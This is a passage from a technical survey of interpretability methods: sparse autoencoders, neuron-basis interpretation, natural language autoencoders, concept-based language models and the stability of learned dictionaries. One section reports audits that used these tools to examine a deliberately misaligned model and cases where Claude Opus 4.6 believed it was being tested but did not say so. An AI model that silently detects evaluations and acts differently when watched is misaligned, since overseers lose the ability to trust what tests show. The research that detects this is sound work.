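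Even a few common shapes could matter if they take up much of a dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) simulated a case in which the most common feature was a shape that could always be represented better by tiling it with more latents. A dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. In other experiments, the points on a shape varied in distance from the origin as well as in position around it, and the benefit of adding latents soon levelled off. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way, so they may be harmless. Michaud and colleagues could not tell which case is typical of real models, because they did not know the features' shapes or how often each feature occurs.

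## The case for reading neurons or written descriptions instead

Researchers can interpret a model's vectors without first learning a dictionary of latents. One approach uses the network's own neurons, which some researchers now think are mostly clear enough to name. Another has a language model describe each activation vector in sentences. Both attracted new interest in 2026.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

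The neurons in question are the inner units of a transformer's MLP blocks. In many current language models, each one takes two readings of the residual stream x, along learned directions g and u, and combines them into an activation:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smoothed ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first reading works as a gate for the second. If the gate reading is 3, second readings of 2 and −2 give activations of about 5.7 and −5.7. If the gate reading is −3, the same second readings give about −0.3 and 0.3. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these the neuron's two poles.

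The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. The output of the whole block is

a1 w1 + a2 w2 + ... + aN wN

This is the same kind of sum that a sparse autoencoder computes, but it is exact, and the directions come from the model's own training, so there is no second network to train. The neurons could still be useless to a reader if too many of them mattered on each input, or if each responded to many unrelated things.

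In 2023, neurons seemed to have both faults. The rater in Bricken and colleagues' comparison could not form a hypothesis about the median neuron, and a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits through a model. In November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing the insides of models, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

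### Cats, cars and dogs

Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field gave up on neurons because it misread its most famous examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of those examples in the image classifier InceptionV1.

One InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes the older interpretation, that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". The new interpretation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that appears in both.

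The other example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this for superposition, in which the network had apparently stored the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. This is a serious objection, because storing a feature this way doesn't help the network unless a later part recovers it.

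InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Cammarata then found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones used one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had one for each kind. If networks packed unrelated concepts together because they lacked space, the smallest ones should have done so the most.

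Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's new uses develop from its old ones. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think the first and last uses were unrelated.

These results weaken the best-known evidence for superposition in real networks. They don't affect the toy models, which only showed that training produces superposition when the data are suitable. Heimersheim, who co-wrote *Spokes, not a Ring*, also doubts the essay's compression experiments, many of which retrain a layer with as few as 10 neurons. Superposition needs many dimensions to work well. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.3 in size in 10 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in 4,096, so a layer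 with 10 neurons would gain little from it.

Another image classifier, AlexNet, provides contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations using its neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those using principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could blame its architecture too, but that explanation would need testing.

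### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata included them partly because early reviewers wanted a number.

Estimates of how many neurons have one job depend on which activations count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Whether these weak responses are part of the neuron's job or additional jobs is a matter of judgement. Cammarata examined small samples more closely, counting strong activations, and found that about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That is an easier standard to meet than having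 one job.

A commenter replying to Heimersheim in *StefanHex's Shortform* questioned whether the distinction is real. Cat faces and car fronts could be one category, the "front of a four-limbed, forward moving object, with two circles above a line". Nobody calls a cat neuron polysemantic for responding to kittens, lions and drawings of Garfield. On this view, the 90 per cent partly measures how closely the network's categories resemble ours. That is still useful to know, because people have to read the descriptions, but it is not a discovery about how networks store information.

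Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this difficulty in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, by examining what a neuron does instead of whether the texts that activate it look alike. They trace which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use the output, then group these small circuits into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. Exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

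### How few neurons matter, and how well descriptions predict them

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks the few blocks of neurons, or experts, that process each token. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 expert neuron activations in each layer and silenced the other 92.2 per cent. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9 per cent. The number of neurons kept is close to the number of active latents in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

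inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this test left one part of the model untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. If all the neurons compete for places together, 12 per cent are enough to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, so the model is still fairly sparse.

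A bigger concern is whether the result holds for other models. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models have no separate experts, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, an average of about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers, which is far too many for a person to read. The number also rose with size in the three other families without experts, though only 1.4-fold in one.

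The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly code will seem to specialise in code, whatever it computes. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models by similarity instead of by router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

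An average loss can also hide damage to something the model rarely does. And a person who reads only the strongest activations will miss a concept that many weak ones carry together. A thousand neurons that each add 0.01 along one direction move the vector as far along it as one neuron that adds 10. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 per cent. That makes the problem less likely to be common, but it still matters to an auditor looking for a rare behaviour.

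Their second set of tests concerns descriptions, which AI research agents wrote for each neuron after running experiments on it. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. "Places in the American West" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random ones nearly as well as "Colorado" would. The accuracy is also a poor guide to how a description performs on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge makes mistakes on 5 per cent of passages of either kind. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would pick out about 51, only about one of them correctly.

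Two further tests are harder to pass. In one, the researchers silenced a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations token by token. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible simulation could have undone. In the other, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. They would be unlikely to manage this if the descriptions merely summarised coincidences in that collection.

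These results all depend on the text researchers test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for the same measurements on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. Interpretability is most useful on unfamiliar inputs like these, where an auditor can predict the least about the model's behavior from reading the prompt.

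### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated inputs and still have a simple effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

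To read outputs, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages over many positions in text to estimate which concepts a vector at a given layer represents. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is about outputs, so the John neuron passes the test even though a person who sees that it is active still doesn't know whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. Errors in the lens also affect the result. Anthropic noted in October 2026 that some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average, and described an improved version that mostly discards them.

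Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. But Henry's fitted directions changed considerably from layer to layer. Both results can be true if later layers add new components for a concept while still responding to the old ones.

### More facts than neurons

Heimersheim doubts that neurons are enough, mainly because language models seem to carry out more independent computations than they have neurons. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" into "basketball". It stores so many such facts that it would run out of neurons if each fact needed its own. Heimersheim thinks networks probably solve this with computation in superposition, where a set of neurons computes more functions than there are neurons in the set. He also worries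 that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly suggest a plausible but incomplete account of what it does.

Shone and Dunlap offer a partial answer. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Neurons for basketball, athletes and Chicago could each contribute to hundreds of facts while still representing a recognizable concept. Facts would then be spread across many neurons but still be readable. This finding does not yet show that the contributions we can name are enough to produce the right answer, or that the remaining contributions are unimportant.

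The residual stream poses a different problem because it has no neurons of its own. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, reading a residual stream vector would mean adding up contributions from many layers, and the labels wouldn't cover what attention contributes.

Clean neurons also don't remove superposition from the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which write into a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions. If even a small fraction of them write different concepts, their output directions must overlap. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream to use something like superposition because it needs compression much more, but thinks that superposition in the MLP neurons as well would cause too much interference. This seems to fit the evidence better than the view that both use superposition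 or that neither does. Cammarata's findings bear mostly on whether neurons are arbitrary mixtures, and the argument from limited dimensions is strongest for the residual stream.

### Describing a vector in sentences

Neurons and latents both give the reader a list that someone still has to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this complaint about the company's earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, saying they "don't speak for themselves".

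The alternative is to use ordinary text as the code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) combine two language models. The activation verbalizer takes a vector x from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor receives only that description and produces a vector x′. Training rewards the pair for making x′ close to x, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. Because the description consists of discrete words, gradients can't pass from the reconstructor back to the verbalizer. The researchers instead use reinforcement learning, which tries out descriptions and makes the successful ones more likely.

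A sentence can express things that a list of active features leaves out, such as which property belongs to which object, but listing many features in sentences takes a lot of text. In the earlier example, there were about 10^442 ways to choose 100 active features from a million, so specifying one such set takes about 1,470 bits. If fluent English carries about three bits per token, a description would need nearly 500 tokens to identify the features, and more to give their strengths. A shorter description has to leave out some features or use words in unusual ways.

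In the most informative test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The researchers knew what was wrong with the model, so an agent couldn't succeed with a merely plausible explanation. But an agent could follow up several of the autoencoder's descriptions and discard the false ones, so success doesn't require most of them to be true.

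Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The audit found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, according to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The blog monkfrom.earth puts the rate for Claude at 26 per cent on problems from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

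### Fluent but false

Those checks matter because accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbalizer writes "legal" for French texts and "French" for legal ones, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. It would then reconstruct the vectors accurately from wrong descriptions. Two models that start from ordinary English are unlikely to develop such an obvious swap, but they could gradually develop subtler private conventions, especially if these convey more information in fewer words.

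False details can also remain in descriptions because they don't lower the reward. "A French contract drafted by an anxious lawyer" earns the same reward as "a French contract" if the reconstructor ignores the lawyer's mood. A reader can't tell from the text which details the reconstructor used.

The hardest errors to catch are reasonable descriptions that go beyond what the model has worked out. If a vector represents "capital" and "France", the verbalizer might write "Paris" from its own knowledge before the model has retrieved the answer. The reconstruction would not necessarily get worse, since "Paris" is a good clue to both concepts. Similarly, a verbalizer might recognise a typical benchmark problem and write that the model suspects a test. The large gap between SWE-bench and real use is therefore weaker evidence of what Claude believes than it first appears.

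Researchers can check a claim in a description by deleting it, rebuilding the vector from the edited text, and putting that vector back into the model. If removing "suspects a test" changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, and removing an equally long but irrelevant phrase does not, the claim probably corresponds to something the model uses.

One could check the whole method by training it on a network with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning it, and standard statistics found brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions. They warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. A tool that writes fluent English needs this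 check even more, because its explanations will sound plausible whether or not there is anything to explain.

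## Models in which named features come first and the dense vector is computed from them

Sparse autoencoders, neuron labels and written descriptions all start from dense vectors that a network has already learned to use. A system can also be built the other way round. Named features are switched on, each has its own vector, and the rest of the model works with their weighted sum:

x = k1 K1 + k2 K2 + ... + kn Kn

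In these models, the dense vector is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by the feature's strength, so each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. A dictionary fitted after training uses the same kind of sum to approximate an existing vector. Suppose "legal" is active at strength 0.5, and its vector has a dot product of 4 with the vector that the last layer uses to score the word "court". "Legal" then adds 2 to the score for "court", and switching it off removes 2.

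This calculation doesn't guarantee that the vector labelled "legal" represents only that concept, or that the list of names includes everything the model needs. Most problems with these designs occur because one of these two conditions doesn't hold.

### Rewriting an image as a list of words

Computational linguists had earlier turned dense word embeddings into sparse, nonnegative ones so that a word's code would read like a short list of its properties. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) applies similar constraints to CLIP, a model that embeds images and texts in a shared space. The paper cites studies in which people described things with up to 20 properties.

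SpLiCE's dictionary contains the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. Each entry's vector is CLIP's embedding of that word or phrase, so every vector has a name from the start. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) explains that SpLiCE leaves the image model unchanged and searches for weights that keep both the squared reconstruction error and the total weight small. Typically, 10 to 30 entries are active for an image. SpLiCE rules out negative weights because "tiger" has no obvious opposite and antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP's space.

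The rebuilt embeddings nearly matched CLIP's accuracy at zero-shot classification, which assigns an image to the class whose name has the closest text embedding. They matched the original embeddings much less closely. The researchers conclude that SpLiCE keeps the meaning of an image and loses other details, such as lighting. That may be right, but the test favours their method because it requires only the part of an image's embedding that text can express, which is the part SpLiCE tries to keep. Finding near-identical photographs might depend on the rest.

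The word lists can also reveal correlations in a dataset. In CIFAR100, a standard collection of labelled images, SpLiCE showed that "woman" and "swimwear" tended to occur together.

### Concept blocks assigned by hand

SpLiCE takes its vectors from a text encoder. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026), El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues instead learned them from examples whose concepts are known. They tried to rebuild the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. Each embedding is about 1.3 million numbers long.

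They divided the sparse code into blocks of ten numbers and assigned each block to a concept, such as "blond hair", "standing" or "gun". If a prompt doesn't contain the concept, its block is zero. If it does, the block holds ten learned values, which are the same for every prompt that contains the concept. A ReLU and a linear decoder W turn the code y into an embedding:

x′ = W ReLU(y)

Training adjusts W and the block values to bring x′ close to the real embedding. It needs no encoder, and it needs no sparsity penalty because the researchers have already decided where the zeros go. Training on about 1,500 prompts took 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

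To edit an image, they changed the code and generated a picture from the new embedding. In one example, they replaced the "brown hair" block with the "blond hair" block in the code for a brown-haired, blue-eyed girl on a boat, although the training prompts had no blond, blue-eyed character in that setting. They inspected more than 50 such images by eye and found that the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them. They also removed a gun from a character's hand, inserted a coffee and then swapped it for a cola. Some edits changed other parts of the picture too.

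The method is simpler than it looks. A block has the same values whenever it is active, so the decoder always turns it into the same vector. The whole model therefore reduces to

x′ = v(blond hair) + v(blue eyes) + v(boat) + ...

One number per concept, with a freely learned vector, could fit the embeddings as well as ten numbers. El Harzli and colleagues suggest using larger blocks to separate concepts more finely, but larger blocks can't improve the fit unless an encoder lets their values vary between prompts.

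Changing the hair colour from brown to blond adds v(blond hair) − v(brown hair), which is an ordinary steering vector. Training fits all the concepts together, which is an advantage over taking a difference in means. If blond characters hold a gun more often in the training prompts, the joint fit can keep "gun" out of the "blond hair" vector, as long as "gun" is on the list of concepts and blond hair and guns don't always occur together.

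The results show that a few visual concepts combine almost additively in these embeddings. El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case, and they did not compare their edits with those of established image-editing methods. Their example prompts are worded almost identically, so the vectors might not work in a differently worded prompt. Anything missing from the concept list is lost, since two prompts with the same listed concepts get the same embedding. Without a trained encoder, the method also can't identify the concepts in a new prompt.

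### Bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those estimates. A model that identifies birds might estimate "webbed feet" and "hooked beak" before it names the species. A user who sees that it has missed the webbed feet can correct that value and get a new prediction.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original concept bottleneck models of 2020 learned from labels for both the concepts and the answer. Concept labels are expensive to collect, and an incomplete list of concepts can reduce accuracy. A later design, the concept embedding model, relaxed the bottleneck to recover some of the lost accuracy.

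Even a strict bottleneck can pass on information that its feature names don't describe, which is called leakage. Suppose gulls and terns both have wings, but the model gives "has wings" a value of 0.9 for gulls and 0.7 for terns. The second stage can then tell them apart with a threshold at 0.8, though a reader would think the value showed only that the bird has wings. Because training also adjusts the concept values to reduce errors in the answer, it encourages leakage whenever the extra information improves the answer. Changing "has wings" will still affect the prediction exactly as the weights imply, but the name doesn't describe everything the value encodes.

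Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but a model with many concepts could still pass on extra information by switching on an irrelevant one. A more thorough remedy is to train the second stage on the correct concept labels instead of the model's estimates. Gulls and terns then both have the value 1, so the second stage never learns to use the difference, but it also doesn't learn to handle the first stage's mistakes.

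*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of values with a written caption and keeps the captioning stage independent of the classifier. A caption can use any word, so nobody has to fix the vocabulary in advance. The independence matters more than the switch to text, because two stages trained together could learn to pass information that the caption's ordinary meaning doesn't convey, just as they could with numerical values.

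### Language models that use sums of vectors

In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave each token in the vocabulary 16 "sense vectors" that stay the same in every sentence. A transformer computes a non-negative weight for each sense vector of the tokens so far, and the model predicts the next token from the weighted sum.

The largest Backpack had a perplexity of 20.1, against 20.2 for an ordinary transformer. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The Backpack did better than the transformer on two other text collections, but it scored 76.3 against 81.9 on a test of English grammar. It also had 170 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 124 million, and took longer to train. In a shorter run with a smaller model, increasing the number of sense vectors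 per token from one to 16 reduced perplexity from 38.6 to 26.0.

An edit to a sense vector applies in every context. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that the tenth sense vector of words such as "nurse" and "CEO" carried gender stereotypes. They measured bias by dividing the larger of the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" by the smaller, so 1 means no bias. Removing the tenth vector lowered the average from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning how much to remove for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In the transformer, erasing a gender direction from the profession's embedding lowered the average only from 7.02 to 6.72.

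Researchers name a Backpack's sense vectors only after training, however. Training did not assign gender to the tenth vector, and the researchers discovered that it represented gender by inspecting it. The weights also come from an ordinary transformer, so the sum shows which sense vectors affected a prediction but not why they received those weights. Hewitt and colleagues did not test the design at larger sizes.

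Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, took their concepts from a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on GPT-2. Their method, CoCoMix, estimates which of the autoencoder's latents most influence GPT-2's prediction of each next token. It then trains a new model to predict those latents from its own activation vectors. The new model compresses its strongest predictions into one vector, which it inserts into the sequence beside the token's own vector.

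At 1.38 billion parameters, a model trained with CoCoMix matched an ordinarily trained one using 21.5 per cent fewer tokens, although the inserted vectors increase the computation per token. In a shorter comparison at the same size, CoCoMix lowered perplexity from 14.3 to 13.9. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, because inserting blank "pause" tokens at the same places helped less.

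Tack and colleagues found that a small model performed worse when they trained it to predict GPT-2's whole dense vector instead of the selected sparse latents. They suspect that the dense vector contains too much irrelevant detail to be a good training target. A sparse code can therefore be useful for training a network even if it loses information, but this result comes from a model with only 69 million parameters.

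The evidence that changing the concepts controls the model's output is weaker. Tack and colleagues show examples in which strengthening a latent for website addresses makes the model recommend a ticket site, but they don't measure how often this works. The model also keeps all its ordinary activation vectors alongside the inserted ones, so its predictions don't have to depend on the concepts.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

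The largest of these designs is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs described in August 2026. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of 64 instead of always writing the next token. A concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible tokens.

The team first had to label the training text, which came to more than a trillion tokens. Their labelling system, Atlas, produced a library of 33,732 concepts, and a separate model marked which of them occurred in each short passage. A label doesn't specify the token where the concept appears. During training, the model therefore combines its estimates for the masked tokens in a passage into the probability that at least one of them expresses the concept:

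1 − (1 − k1)(1 − k2)(1 − k3)...

For estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes the result towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

To limit leakage, the team often replaced the model's estimates with the Atlas labels before passing them on. In tests at about a billion parameters, they either kept doing this half of the time or phased it out. Language performance was the same either way. But when a judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's vector matched its name, the score reached about 3.7 when they kept using the labels and stalled near 2.6 when they phased them out. A vector can therefore come to represent something other than the name assigned to it in advance.

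To measure how much the concept layer as a whole reduced performance, the team trained matched models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The reduction did not grow with scale. It was probably largest in the smallest models, where the concept layer made up 89 per cent of the parameters, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different training data, so the matched comparison is better evidence of the concept layer's effect.

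Steering was disappointing at first. The team added vectors for 72 random concepts to the model's activations, and a judge model scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
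| Steering after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

A concept can have its own vector and still be hard to control. After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the team steered. The model had never been given an added concept vector before. Further training, which included responding to such vectors, improved steering, but only to about the level that a simple prompt had reached earlier.

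Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that concept made publishing words less likely, but it also promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints", whose output vectors happened to point the other way. The team fixed this by lowering only the scores of words aligned with the concept.

### The unnamed remainder

Even 33,732 names don't cover everything a language model needs. "Legal" and "formal tone" may describe a contract accurately without determining the client's surname or the next digit of a date. Steerling-8B therefore computes its vector as

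x = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model learns 101,196 unnamed concepts during training, three for every named one. Someone has to interpret the unnamed ones afterwards, as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The residual is an ordinary dense vector containing whatever the concepts don't capture.

Concepts can also leak through the unnamed parts. If an unnamed concept also represents "legal", switching off the named one won't remove the idea. The team penalized correlations between the named and unnamed parts, but the penalty covers only linear relationships. The measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

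Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a concept layer that cuts the direct path from the transformer to the output, so every prediction must go through concepts. The design that Madsen and colleagues report is less strict. Its residual is defined as the transformer's original vector minus the two concept parts, so adding all three gives back that vector exactly, even if the concepts are meaningless. The model relies on its concepts because training randomly drops some of the residual.

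The team reports that, before instruction training, concepts account for 88 per cent of the model's predictions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts and adds up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. This method attributes 10/11 of the prediction, or 91 per cent, to the concepts, although their contributions cancel out and the net score equals the residual's contribution.

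Most designs that avoid a remainder, meaning a part of the vector not computed from named features, have an easier task or lose information. The supervised autoencoder discards whatever its list of features omits, and a bird classifier may not need much beyond its list. Including a remainder in a model of general language means accepting an important point made by defenders of dense vectors, that a network uses information nobody has named.

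In the billion-parameter tests, removing the residual also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, from about 36 to 31 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The model without the residual still had all its unnamed concepts, so one restricted to the named concepts would presumably lose more.

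## Whether different dictionaries find the same features

The designers of Steerling-8B named some of its concepts before training it, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to find its features in a network that already exists. If those features are real units of the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find them too. Researchers have tested this by changing the random starting point, the dictionary size or the training data. The agreement they report ranges from 26 to 94 per cent, partly because they compared different things and counted matches differently.

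Most studies compare feature directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Matched directions can still differ, since at a similarity of 0.7 only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

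### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the output of one MLP block in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two autoencoders each had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction, each time making the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent.

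Even across nine training runs of the Pythia dictionary, each with a different seed, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one run appeared in none of the others. Some of these "orphans" had clear explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in another run responded to fragments inside longer words. A single dictionary will therefore miss some interpretable latents.

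The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or let more latents be active, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. This helps explain why earlier results looked better. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports similar results from training runs with two different seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found matches for 94 per cent of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, but they compared only decoder directions and didn't require one-to-one pairs.

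Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual latents. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2's residual stream and estimated how likely each latent was to have a match in another run. The average was about 75 per cent, but few latents were close to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The table shows some of their results for different designs.

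| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most stable but also the least accurate. However, JumpReLU matches the most accurate TopK dictionary with a third as many unstable latents, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how stable a dictionary is. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of the latents in the main TopK set-up were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

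The unstable latents also mattered less. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and their explanations mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

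Many unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Many sets of directions can describe a plane, just as one can draw a map's axes at any angle, and each run found a different set. Bhalla and colleagues give a similar explanation, that different runs tile a curved shape in different ways. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run spanned much the same space as those of another. But that space effectively had about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the residual stream, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be for a plane.

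### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by "stitching" them together. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the new latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, so the rebuilt vector contained it twice.

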